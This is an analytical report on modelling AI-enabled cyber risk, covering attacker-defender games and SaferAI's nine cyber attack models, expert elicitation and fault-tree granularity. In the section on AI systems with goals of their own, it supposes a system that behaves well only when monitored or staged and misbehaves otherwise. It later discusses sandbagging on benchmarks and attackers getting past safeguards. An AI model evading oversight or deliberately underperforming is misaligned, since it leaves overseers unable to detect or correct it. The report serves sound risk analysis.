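Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the formula as a useful first indicator. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, whether the risk comes from terrorism, natural hazards or engineered systems. If a probability is a degree of confidence, as Kaplan and Garrick define it, an expert can be 80% confident that a gang will attack by email.

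Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that attackers act on what they know, which may differ from what the defender knows and may include the defender's own assessment. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who sees the ranking might avoid the top two, expecting strong defences, and the bottom two, expecting failure. The attacks ranked most likely would then have no chance of happening. If the attacker instead chose the top-ranked attack, the ranking's top prediction would come true even if the ranking were random.

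Keeping the assessment secret does not remove the problem. In another of their invented examples, an attacker can afford only one of two attacks. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people if there is no defence, 100,000 if the defender has concentrated on that attack, and 200,000 if the defender has spread the budget over both. Before striking, the attacker may be able to find out whether one or both attacks will work. The expected deaths are:

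| What the attacker can find out | Defend only against B | Defend lightly against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so the attacker chooses B | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work; if not, the attacker tries A | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each will work; if both will, the attacker chooses A | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The defender's probabilities for the two attacks, 30% and 60%, are correct in every row, but the best defence changes with the attacker's research, which the defender may know nothing about. Brown and Cox recommend the option with the smallest expected loss in the worst plausible case, here a light defence against both attacks. This precaution adds 60,000 expected deaths if the attacker turns out to know nothing.

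### Decision trees and influence diagrams

In a decision tree, a branching point can represent a person's choice instead of a chance event. The modeller specifies what that person wants, and the program picks the branch with the best expected result for them. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* suggested converting the DHS tree in this way, so that terrorists would choose the options with the greatest expected damage. The converted tree would use single probabilities for chance events and run on commercial software.

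*Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2009) presents a model in which the defender invests, the attacker responds, and the defender then tries to limit the damage. It demonstrates the model with invented data. Parnell said in Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* (2009) that treating an adversary's decisions as random hazards can change the ranking of risks and may understate them. The researchers would still use probabilities for adversaries' capabilities, targets' vulnerabilities and the consequences of attacks. This division seems right, because criminals choose which firm to attack but not whether their malware works.

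An influence diagram presents the same information more compactly. It is a Bayesian network with two extra kinds of node. A decision node represents someone's choice, and a value node represents what that person gains or loses. An arrow from a variable to a decision node means that the person knows the variable's value when deciding. In the extortion example, the diagram would have decision nodes for the firms' defence and the attackers' route, a chance node for whether the attack succeeds and a value node for the ransom.

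If attackers can see the defence, the model should have an arrow from it to their choice of route, and harm falls by 21%. If they can't see it, the arrow is removed and they have to guess. Attackers who think there is less than a 41% chance that firms have the defence will keep using email, because they expect it to succeed more often than the 5% they would get by switching (6.3% − 0.41 × 3.15% is about 5%). The defence then cuts their success rate from 6.3% to 3.15%, which halves the harm. This gain may not last, since attackers will notice their failures. The National Academies note that large investments in biodefence are also hard to hide, but that a government may be able to conceal how well it could limit the damage after an attack. Such secrecy helps only if knowing the truth would change the attackers' choice.

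### Attacker-defender games

A decision tree can show how attackers respond to a given defence. An attacker-defender game also has the defender choose, taking that response into account. The National Academies describe a version with three moves, in which the defender picks a strategy *d*, the attacker sees it and picks an attack *a*, and the defender responds with a mitigation effort *m*. The solution is:

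minimum over *d* of the maximum over *a* of the minimum over *m* of [damage(*d*, *a*) − mitigation(*d*, *a*, *m*)]

Suppose firms can divide the budget for the email defence between email and supplier accounts. Spending the whole budget on one route halves that route's success rate, and spending part of it has a proportionately smaller effect. If attackers kept the 80/20 split, a dollar spent on email would prevent about five times as much harm as a dollar spent on supplier accounts, so the best plan would be to spend everything on email. In the game, the best plan puts about two thirds of the budget into email and one third into supplier accounts. Both routes then succeed about 4.2% of the time, so attackers gain nothing by switching. The harm is $2.0 million a year, compared with $2.4 million if firms spend everything on email.

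Attacker-defender games usually assume that the attacker wants exactly what the defender wants to avoid. The National Academies cite an al-Qaeda training manual as evidence for this assumption, and note that the defender does better than predicted if the attacker wants something else. The estimate is therefore cautious, provided the modeller hasn't left out a more damaging attack. The assumption is too pessimistic for extortionists, who want ransoms and care about a firm's losses only as leverage.

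Models also make assumptions about what each side knows. In the simplest games, each side knows the other's options and aims, and the attacker also sees the defences. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis that drops the assumption of common knowledge. The defender puts probabilities on the attacker's beliefs and aims and uses them to calculate the attacker's likely choices. For example, suppose that after firms defend their email, attackers' estimates of its success rate are spread evenly between 2% and 6%. The quarter who think it still beats the 5% available through suppliers stay with email, and the rest switch to suppliers. The overall success rate is 4.5%, so harm falls by 28%, which is between the two figures from the simpler models.

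The committee also described a method that generates many possible payoff tables and counts how often each decision is best, so that managers don't overlook a threat that is nearly as serious as the top one. Red teaming, in which people play the attackers and try to win, is a much cheaper check. It can reveal attacks the defender hadn't thought of, but it does not show how to divide a budget among defences.

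These methods are more informative about where attackers will strike than about how often. The committee's decision tree removes the attack-frequency stage. A regulator who needs the expected harm per year still has to estimate the number of attempts from records or expert judgement, then use the game to allocate them among targets.

### Choice in models of AI misuse

Most models of AI misuse still take attackers' choices as inputs. Murray and colleagues fix the actor, the target and the type of attack in each scenario before estimating anything, so their models leave out attackers moving from one scenario to another. Righetti adjusts by hand for the fact that people who expect to succeed are more willing to try, and Halstead and Righetti ask experts how willing each class of attacker is. Nyberg and colleagues' simulator is an exception because its attackers learn where to strike, but it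 does not estimate real-world risk.

A model that holds attackers' choices fixed can understate the uplift from AI as well as overstate the value of defences. Suppose that, before the email defence, an AI tool doubles the success rate of the extortionists' supplier attacks from 5% to 10% and doesn't affect their email attacks. With a fixed 80/20 split between email and supplier attacks, harm rises by 17%. If attackers move to the better route, it rises by 59%. A modeller who looks only at the most common type of attack could miss most of the effect.

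Attackers also choose among AI tools. If a developer adds safeguards that halve its tool's success rate from 6.3% to 3.15%, and a rival's tool has a 5% success rate, attackers can switch to it, and harm again falls by 21%. An evaluation of the first developer's tool alone would put the fall at 50%.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) includes the attacker as a player in a theoretical model. When many AI agents, meaning software that acts on behalf of financial firms, are built on the same AI model, one exploit may work against all of them. If the exploit costs $1 million to develop and yields $10,000 per agent, it isn't worth developing against 50 agents but is very profitable against 500. Better detection can also push an attacker with a fixed amount of effort towards attacks that cause irreversible damage. The paper's numbers are illustrative, so it supports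 the direction of these effects, not their size.

### AI systems with goals of their own

The same problem can arise when the AI system itself is the source of the danger. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson and colleagues note that the main cyber risk frameworks assume human attackers with fairly stable characteristics and leave out AI systems that act as attackers. If the goals of the systems in Carlsmith's argument conflicted with their developers' goals, the systems could look for ways around safeguards, as a human attacker would.

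Suppose a developer monitors 80% of an AI system's actions and blocks every harmful one it sees. If the system causes harm by mistake, whether or not it is monitored, 20% of its harmful actions get through. If it can tell which actions are monitored and misbehaves only in the others, all of its harmful actions get through. A modeller who gives the second possibility a 10% probability should expect 28% to get through. A long record of good behaviour under monitoring is evidence against frequent mistakes, but a system that misbehaves only when unmonitored would produce the same record.

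A game with such a system is harder to set up than one with criminals, because nobody knows the system's goals and there is little history to learn from. Developers can run the same system thousands of times in staged situations, but a system that recognises the staging could behave well there too. A modeller can instead borrow the committee's cautious approach, assume that the system will take the most harmful action open to it, and ask whether the safeguards would hold. This gives an estimate of the harm if the system has goals that would lead it to do so. The modeller still has to estimate the probability that it does, just as the regulator has to estimate the number of extortion attempts.

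## What do the nine published models of AI-enabled cyber attacks show?

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine SaferAI models of cyber attacks. (SaferAI's methodology paper cites this report under Steve Barrett's name.) Each model fixes the attacker, the target and the type of attack. This leaves out the switching between routes that makes criminals hard to model, but it makes the rest of the attack much easier to quantify. Each model places parts of event and fault trees inside a Bayesian network and uses Monte Carlo sampling to calculate a total.

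### Nine scenarios and four factors

The work follows six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios.
2. Divide each scenario into factors that an expert can estimate.
3. Estimate every factor for a world without useful AI, which gives the baseline.
4. Choose tests whose results can stand in for an AI system's capability.
5. Ask experts what each test result implies for each factor.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo sampling.

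Each scenario has four main factors, whose product is the expected damage in dollars:

harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The attackers range from hobbyists to states, on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. The last column of the table shows which way expected harm moved when the models assumed the best AI of late 2025.

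| Scenario | Attacker | Harm with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Redirecting a firm's invoices through phishing | Amateur with up to $1,000 | Up, the largest rise |
| Stealing data and threatening to publish it | One to three people with about $10,000 | Up |
| Stealing login details to sell | One to three people with about $10,000 | Up |
| Flooding a company's systems with traffic | About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Up |
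| Ransomware against a small firm | About ten people with about $1 million | Up |
| Ransomware against a large firm | About ten people with about $1 million | Down |
| Disrupting a smaller power utility | Leading hacking institution | Up |
| Disrupting a larger power utility | Leading hacking institution | Up |
| Espionage | The most capable states | Down |

The two ransomware scenarios and the two utility scenarios form pairs, which test whether AI lets attackers move up to larger and better-defended victims.

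To estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, Murray and colleagues go through the 14 attacker goals in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods, and keep those an attacker cannot do without. Where attackers can reach a goal in several ways, the models join the methods with an AND gate, an OR gate, or a "CHOICE" gate for attackers who can try only one method per attack. For example, attackers can get into a small firm with a fake email, which works 20% of the time, or through outdated software, which works 12.5% of the time. An OR gate gives a 30% chance of getting in. A CHOICE gate gives about 16% if half the attackers choose each method.

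The baseline figures come from government agencies, police, security companies and the press, and a specialist reviewed each model. The main weakness is the lack of data on failed attacks, because attackers publicise their successes and victims often keep quiet. Suppose 15 of 240 extortion attempts succeed, a rate of 6.3%, but the records miss half of the failures. The records would then contain 15 successes in about 127 attempts, or 12%. A modeller who multiplied that rate by a separate and correct count of 240 attempts would predict 28 successes instead of 15.

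### Test scores as the root node

The root node of each network, which has no parents, is a benchmark score. Its value is the hardest task that the AI system can complete. Murray and colleagues looked at 24 cyber benchmarks and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. They rejected most of the others because those benchmarks consisted of multiple-choice questions or used a language model to mark the answers. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay outsiders to report them, and the AI system has to find, exploit or repair each one.

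This requires ranking the tasks by difficulty. For Cybench, Murray and colleagues use the fastest human team's time on each task. BountyBench has no reliable measure of this kind, so they had a language model rank its tasks in four ways, merged the rankings, and had an expert check part of the result. AI systems don't always solve tasks in order of difficulty, so matching a real system to a point on the list is approximate.

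Each factor depends on only one benchmark, either Cybench (for steps that involve cryptography or creative use of tools) or BountyBench (for steps that involve breaking into real systems). Neither tests persuasion, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, although the largest rise in harm is in phishing by amateurs. The phishing result therefore depends on what the estimators inferred about an AI system's emails from its skill at hacking.

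The cyber report gives results for two levels of AI. The "state of the art" level corresponds to completing 55% of Cybench tasks, as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks, as an OpenAI coding agent did. The "saturated" level is a hypothetical system that completes every task in both benchmarks.

SaferAI's two papers define a completed task differently. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues ask experts to imagine a system that solves the task more than nine times out of ten. In the cyber report, a system's score is the hardest task it completes in a single try. If a system has a 30% chance of solving each of the five hardest tasks on a list, it has an 83% chance of solving at least one of them with a single try at each. If it did, its score would overstate its reliability.

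### Nine experts and fifty estimates

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware against a small firm. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. The model has ten factors to estimate at five levels of AI capability, so each expert was asked for 50 estimates in each of two rounds, with a written rationale for each estimate. Superforecasters ran the discussion between the rounds.

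To keep the work manageable, Murray and colleagues did not ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI. Improving one such step with AI can raise the attacker's overall chance of success by at most 18% in relative terms. Leaving out several steps can miss a larger effect. Five steps at 85% all succeed only 44% of the time, so an AI tool that made all five certain would more than double the attacker's chance.

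The experts agreed fairly well about probabilities and much less about quantities, such as the number of attackers. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Part of this may be because a probability cannot go above 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts who disagreed with the group gave wider ranges, as someone aware of being an outlier probably should. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts hardly adjusted their ranges. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently having overlooked it. Another gave the same answer for one factor at all five levels of capability. Each of the nine experts carries 11% of the weight, so mistakes like these can move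 the result.

### Turning answers into distributions

To run the Monte Carlo sampling, Murray and colleagues fit a distribution to each expert's range. For probabilities they use the beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can lean to either side. For quantities they use a variant called PERT, which has a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b*. Its average is:

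(a + 4m + b) / 6

They ask for the most likely value because experts tend to report it even when asked for an average. The two can differ widely. If the damage from an attack lies between $50,000 and $1 million and is most likely to be $200,000, the average is about $308,000. Multiplying the experts' most likely values together would therefore understate the harm.

In each run of the simulation, the program picks one expert at random and draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, which keeps each expert's answers together. Suppose one expert expects 100 attempts with a 1% success rate, and another expects 1,000 attempts with a 10% success rate. They predict 1 and 100 successes, which average 50.5. If the program picked an expert separately for each factor, it would also combine one expert's number of attempts with the other's success rate. Both such combinations give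 10 successes, so the average would fall to about 30.

Within one expert's answers, however, the program draws each factor separately. An expert who underestimates AI in general will err in the same direction on all ten factors, but the simulation often combines a low draw for one factor with a high draw for another. This makes the resulting range too narrow, as happens whenever estimates that share a hidden cause are drawn separately and then added or multiplied.

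### What the models found

Expected harm rose with state-of-the-art AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and it was significantly higher still at the saturated level. Murray and colleagues found no clear relationship between the attackers' skill and the size of the rise, so the models don't support either the common idea that AI mainly helps beginners or the idea that it mainly helps experts.

The two falls, in espionage and in ransomware against large firms, deserve some suspicion. Language models acting as experts supplied these estimates, with the rationale that the AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But Murray and colleagues point to a second cause. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. For example, the baseline damage ranges from $50,000 to $1 million, with a most likely value of $200,000 and an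 average of $308,000. If an estimator raises the most likely value by 10% to $220,000 but narrows the range to between $150,000 and $300,000, the average falls by 28% to about $222,000.

The same effect could have reduced the uplift in some of the other scenarios without turning it negative. A simple way to separate the two causes would be to re-run the models with the baseline's range widths around the new best guesses.

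To find out which factors drove the change, Murray and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. In a model that multiplies its factors, this means comparing the logarithms of each factor's growth. If the number of attackers doubles, the chance of success rises by half and nothing else changes, the harm triples. The increase in attackers accounts for log 2 / log 3, or 63%, of the change, and the higher chance of success accounts for the other 37%.

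None of the four factors was the main driver across the scenarios, and a factor that dominated in one could be negligible or even negative in another. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest driver. The simulated experts attributed this to the police attention that more attempts attract and to attackers' lack of infrastructure for them. Each factor's share of the change in harm doesn't show how large the change was, because the absolute values of the shares add up to 100% whether harm rose by 5% or tenfold.

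The summary of the cyber report lists three attack steps where AI helped most: getting in, running malicious code and causing the final damage. The detailed results add spreading through a network and gaining higher privileges, but Murray and colleagues stress that the pattern is inconsistent. The chance of the whole attack succeeding rose in seven scenarios. Expected harm also rose in seven, but the two sets are slightly different. In the data theft scenario, the chance of success did not improve, and expected harm rose partly because of a large increase in the number of attacks.

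The models give only weak evidence that AI lets attackers reach larger victims. The number of ransomware gangs attacking small firms rose, but the number attacking large firms increased little. For power utilities, the number of attackers rose more for large targets, while the number of successful attacks rose more for small ones.

Uncertainty was wide and grew with the AI's capability in nearly every scenario. In the scenario that human experts estimated, the average lies above the range that contains the middle half of the results, which happens when a minority of runs give very large totals. For example, if nine runs give $1 million and one gives $50 million, the average is $5.9 million. Murray and colleagues found that learning the true value of any one of the four factors would reduce the uncertainty by about the same amount, so research on a single factor would leave most of it in place.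 They advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

### Simulated experts

Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the uplift figures for the other eight scenarios by simulating five fictional cybersecurity specialists. A human expert then checked all its answers for implausible ones. The simulated and human panels can be compared on a whole model only in the small-firm ransomware scenario.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were each 70% lower, the total would be lower by a factor of 37. The overall results differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases, with the human experts expecting the larger increase in harm.

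Nobody knows which panel was more accurate. If the human experts were, the totals in the other eight scenarios are probably too low, as Murray and colleagues suggest.

The simulated experts also gave lower estimates of an AI system's help to attackers as the tasks it could do got harder more often than the human experts did. This is a logical error, because both groups knew that a system able to do a hard task could do all the easier ones too. The language model may have responded to how relevant a particular task looked. The human experts saw all five tasks side by side, which would have made a falling estimate easier to notice.

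A separate test in the methodology paper gave a more favourable result. The researchers took AI systems with known scores on both benchmarks and asked for an estimate of the same quantity from each score. The paired estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. This is good evidence of consistency, though consistent estimates can still be wrong.

### A chain with a shared root

Murray and colleagues chose a Bayesian network without time steps because they had a one-year horizon and little data. They also considered trees, but thought these handle shared causes and uncertain inputs less well. Models that track a system through time need many rates that nobody has measured, and methods that compute with intervals instead of single probabilities can be slow.

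In practice, a plain causal chain with the same inputs would give the same answer as the network. Both published levels of AI fix the benchmark scores, which leaves a causal chain whose result the program multiplies by three quantities. Murray and colleagues acknowledge in the cyber report that their network cannot answer arbitrary questions, such as how likely success at one step is given success at another, because the experts estimated too few of the probabilities. It does give the overall chance of success, which is what they wanted from it.

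Including a benchmark score as a root is useful when the score is uncertain, because a change in it then moves many factors together. But this network has two such roots, and roots are independent unless the modeller links them. Suppose each score is equally likely to leave the harm unchanged or triple it. If the two scores are independent, the expected harm is four times the baseline. If they rise and fall together, as scores on two tests of hacking skill probably would, it is five times the baseline.

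### Conditioning only on the previous step

The exact rule for a chain conditions each step's probability on all the earlier steps. Murray and colleagues ask experts to condition only on the previous step and the benchmark score. They argue that this is equivalent because the attack fails if any step fails. The attack does fail in that case, but the shortcut also requires that success at one step implies success at every earlier step.

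The shortcut is exact if "disabled the backups" covers only attackers who got into the network and then disabled them. It is inaccurate if the phrase also covers attackers who never got in but could have disabled the backups given the chance.

The extortion network, in which half the attempts use a strong AI tool and half a weak one, uses the second meaning:

- All earlier steps: 0.30 × 0.433 × 0.485 = 6.3%
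- Previous step only: 0.30 × 0.433 × 0.433 = 5.6%

The last figure differs because attackers who pass two steps are more likely to have the strong tool than those who pass one. The shortcut gives an expected harm of $2.7 million a year instead of $3.0 million. The gap is small with three steps, but with ten steps of this kind the shortcut would give about a third of the correct probability.

The methodology paper describes the estimates as conditional on success at the previous steps, not just the one before. An expert who imagines an attack that has gone well so far will give roughly the right number. But the order of steps in the models may not match the order in a real attack, and attackers may return to the same step several times. In those cases, the expert has no clear picture of what has already happened.

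Fixing the benchmark score removes part of the problem. If the AI tool were the only thing the steps had in common, they would be independent once the tool was known, and the two calculations would agree. But the steps also share the attackers' own skill and the victims' carelessness. Each scenario limits how much these vary by specifying a class of attacker and a type of firm, though one ten-person gang can still be more skilled than another.

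### What the models leave out

Murray and colleagues list many omissions, usually justified by simplicity or the resources required. For example, they leave out the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers. They also chose not to use copulas, mathematical tools that make variables move together without a stated cause.

Leaving out such links affects the average as well as the range. Suppose there will be either 200 or 400 attempts, and either 3% or 6% will succeed, with even odds in both cases. The expected number of successes is 13.5 if the two are unrelated and 15 if the high values occur together. Sampling one expert at a time restores some of this link, but only where the same expert gives high figures for both.

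The models also make no allowance for unlisted routes to success. Engineers normally add a small "leak" probability to a gate to cover causes that nobody listed, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero to keep their first version simple. This makes the estimated chance of success too low, and it can make the uplift from AI look too high. For example, a model might estimate that an attack succeeds 2% of the time without AI and 6% with it, a threefold increase. If an unlisted route also works 1% of the time in both cases, the true figures are about 3% and 6.9%, a 2.3-fold increase.

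Rare and very costly attacks are another gap, because few people can correctly include an event they have never seen in an average. If 99 out of 100 successful attacks cost $200,000 each and one costs $20 million, the average is $398,000, almost twice the typical cost. Murray and colleagues would model these rare attacks separately.

All nine models assume that defences stay the same, on the grounds that attackers tend to adopt AI faster than defenders. This may be realistic for small firms over one year. It is less realistic at the saturated level, because defenders could also use AI systems that can find every flaw in BountyBench.

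The models' most consequential omission is the possibility that benchmark scores understate what an AI system can do, either because the testers did not try hard enough or because the system deliberately performed badly (sandbagging). In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to outweigh every other parameter once someone includes it, since it would push all the estimates down together. Averaging over nine scenarios would not correct such a shared error. A 20% chance that the real harm is ten times the estimate would raise the expected harm to 2.8 times the estimate.

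Adding the nine totals would not give the overall cyber risk from AI, because the scenarios are narrow, leave out many attacks and overlap in places. In the scenario about stolen login details, for example, most of the harm comes from ransomware attacks by people who buy those details.

### Benchmarks and AI systems since 2025

The models estimate the risk from a new AI system using its test results, so once a system completes every task, they give the same estimate for it and for any stronger successor. To distinguish between such systems, a modeller has to choose harder tests and ask the experts again.

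The state-of-the-art level is already well out of date. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the April 2026 results of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as among the largest jumps in cyber capability since the institute began testing. The saturated level is probably the better guide to the strongest current systems, but the human experts were least certain at that level.

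Testers have moved towards longer exercises, in which a system has to carry an attack through several dependent stages. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), the security company Irregular tested an open-weight model, which anyone can download, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. GLM-5.2 showed technical depth comparable to leading closed models on short tasks but solved none of the multi-stage scenarios, where GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better. AISI found a similar split, with GLM-5.2 matching a four-month-old closed model on narrow tasks and a seven-month-old one on simulated networks.

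This is a problem for a root node that records the hardest single task. Two systems with the same score get the same risk estimate, even if only one can carry out a whole attack. The experts estimate each step as if the attacker will use the AI well at every stage, but a criminal with little skill may not manage that unless the system can coordinate the stages itself.

The gap between short and long tasks may not last. Irregular next tested GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the model completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a different test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers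 say*.

Irregular also examined how GLM-5.3 found flaws that testers had planted in open-source software. Code the model had memorized in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. In some runs this code gave an early clue, and in others it only supported a finding the model had already made. BountyBench also draws on real software, so memorization could inflate its scores too. The experts inferred a system's capabilities from the tasks it can solve. A system that remembers part of the answer may be less capable than they inferred, and the risk models would then overstate the risk.

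SaferAI has since evaluated GLM-5.2 itself and found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI set.

The result on refusals is relevant to an assumption in all nine cyber models, that every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI. Murray and colleagues considered adding a factor for the chance of getting past a developer's safeguards, but left it out because determined attackers could still do so with most systems. The assumption fits GLM-5.2, but for closed systems it matters more as safeguards improve. Suppose a strong closed model would multiply the harm by six, but only one attacker in five can get past its safeguards, while a weaker open model triples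 the harm and everyone can use it. If the other attackers stay at the baseline, the closed model only doubles the total harm, so the weaker model is more dangerous.

So far there is little evidence to confirm or refute the estimates. Murray and colleagues plan to register predictions before uplift studies take place and compare them with the results. They also predict that when AI systems saturate BountyBench, the number of attacks per gang that both steal and lock a victim's data will rise substantially, enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice. Attributing such a rise to AI will be difficult because AI systems and criminal habits are changing at the same time. Murray and colleagues advise anyone attempting this to record the capabilities of the best open-weight systems separately from those of the best closed systems.

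## How finely should a scenario be divided?

SaferAI's ten-factor model of ransomware attacks on small firms required 50 estimates per round from each expert. A coarser version could have two factors, the number of successful attacks a year and the average loss, and a finer one could have a hundred. Modellers call this level of detail granularity, and they have to choose it whether they are building a chain, a network or a simulation.

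### The case for more steps

Murray and colleagues argue that small questions are easier to answer well. Someone estimating how likely an attacker is to get into a firm, for example, must weigh up fake emails, outdated software and the firm's defences all at once. Murray and colleagues cite no experiment for this claim, but there is some indirect evidence. Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, describe two studies in which people often judged "A or B" to be less likely than one of them alone, which it cannot be. The errors were consistent with people averaging the two likelihoods. Someone who averaged the two ways into a firm, 20% by email and 12.5% through outdated software, would put the chance of getting in at 16%, when the right answer is 30%. A modeller avoids this mistake by asking about each route separately and combining the answers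 with an OR gate.

Smaller steps are also easier to connect to benchmarks, because most of them measure a narrow skill. A BountyBench score, for example, is much better evidence about the software route than about the email route. If an AI tool raises the success rate of the software route from 12.5% to 40% and leaves the email route unchanged, the chance of getting in rises from 30% to 52%. An expert who estimates only the overall chance of getting in has to do this calculation by intuition.

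A more detailed model can also reveal a bottleneck. Suppose the tool doubles an attacker's chance of locking the files, from 30% to 60%, but leaves the chance of disabling the backups at 30%. A model with one number for both steps would show the attacker's chance of doing both rising from 9% to 18%, but not that the backups are now the main obstacle.

### The case for fewer steps

Experts often know outcomes without knowing what caused them. A consultant who has investigated hundreds of incidents may know that 37% of serious break-in attempts succeed. If the modeller asks only about attacks through email and software, the estimate comes to 30%, because it leaves out attacks through suppliers' accounts, which succeed 10% of the time. The consultant's overall figure includes those attacks even if nobody names them.

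Experts may also have different mechanisms in mind when they estimate the parts of a step. Suppose the modeller splits disabling the backups into reaching the backup system and deleting the copies. One expert imagines an attacker with an ordinary employee's account, who has a 90% chance of reaching the system and a 20% chance of deleting anything. Another imagines an attacker who needs an administrator's account, which is hard to get (20%) but makes deletion easy (90%). Both experts give the attacker an 18% chance overall. Averaging their answers for each part gives 55% and 55%, and the product is 30%, which neither of them believes. SaferAI's simulation avoids this by keeping each expert's answers together instead of averaging them step by step.

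Listing parts separately can also hide the connections between them. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a paper on the psychology of risk, gives engineering examples. Designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together. A fault tree that treated the five systems as separate would have made the plant look much safer than it was.

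Finally, dividing a scenario more finely costs more money because experts have to make more estimates. If SaferAI had split each of its ten factors in two, each expert would have had to make 100 estimates per round for one scenario.

### How errors and dependencies add up

If experts estimate the probability of each of ten steps 10% too low, the product of their estimates is 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 of the true value, or 65% too low. With three steps, it would be 27% too low.

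Errors in different directions partly cancel. If each of the ten estimates is equally likely to be 10% too high or 10% too low, the product falls between 22% too low and 16% too high about two-thirds of the time.

Splitting one large question into ten small ones improves the estimate only if the individual errors shrink enough. To match a single estimate that is 10% too low, ten probabilities that are multiplied together and share the same bias must each be within about 1% of the truth. If their errors are independent, about 3% each is enough. Some shared bias is likely when the same people answer all ten questions.

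More steps also mean more possible dependencies. The number of pairs among *n* parameters is:

n × (n − 1) / 2

A model with five parameters has 10 pairs that could be dependent, and a model with ten has 45. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume all parameters are independent, and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping malware avoid detection.

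Modelling the correlations is difficult because they are also uncertain. Suppose two steps each have a 30% chance of success. The chance that both succeed is 9% if they are independent, 13% if their correlation is 0.2, and 22% if it is 0.6. Jackson and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in such extra numbers can defeat the purpose of adding them. In this example the correlation is still worth including, because anyone sure that it lies between 0.2 and 0.6 can rule out 9%.

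Two approaches require fewer estimates. The modeller can merge the two steps into one question, so that the expert's answer already includes the correlation. Or, if one common cause, such as the attacker's AI tool, explains all the correlations, the modeller can add it as a variable. If the tool is either strong or weak, a ten-step Bayesian network then needs 21 numbers, instead of 55 for ten probabilities and 45 correlations.

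### Experiments with pruned fault trees

The layout of a fault tree can change people's estimates. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested this in *Fault Trees* (1978) with a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. As Slovic and colleagues describe it, 93 college students saw six named causes and a branch for "all other problems", and estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Two smaller groups saw "pruned" trees with three of the six causes removed. These groups should have given "other" a much larger share, since it now had to cover the missing causes.

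The researchers then repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw a pruned one.

| Who saw the pruned tree | Causes removed | "Other" with the full tree | What "other" should have been | What people gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starter, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
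| 16 mechanics | Starter, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Most of the missing share went to the causes still shown. Students who saw the first pruned tree attributed 43% of failures to the battery, while those who saw the full tree attributed 26% to it.

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, but their figures suggest the mechanics did somewhat better than that. The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", while students with the same tree moved 16%. Expertise seems to have helped, although the groups were small and even the mechanics gave "other" less than half the share it should have had.

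A second study produced the same result, and also found that people who saw a pruned tree gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. This weakens the case for asking experts for overall figures, because an expert who has seen an incomplete list of routes may give a total that is too low. A modeller who wants both a total and a tree should ask for the total before showing anyone the tree.

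Fischhoff and colleagues also found that adding detail to the whole tree had only small effects, but that people gave a cause more weight when it was split into two branches. A modeller who divides the routes that worry them most and lumps the rest together may therefore unintentionally raise their estimates for those routes.

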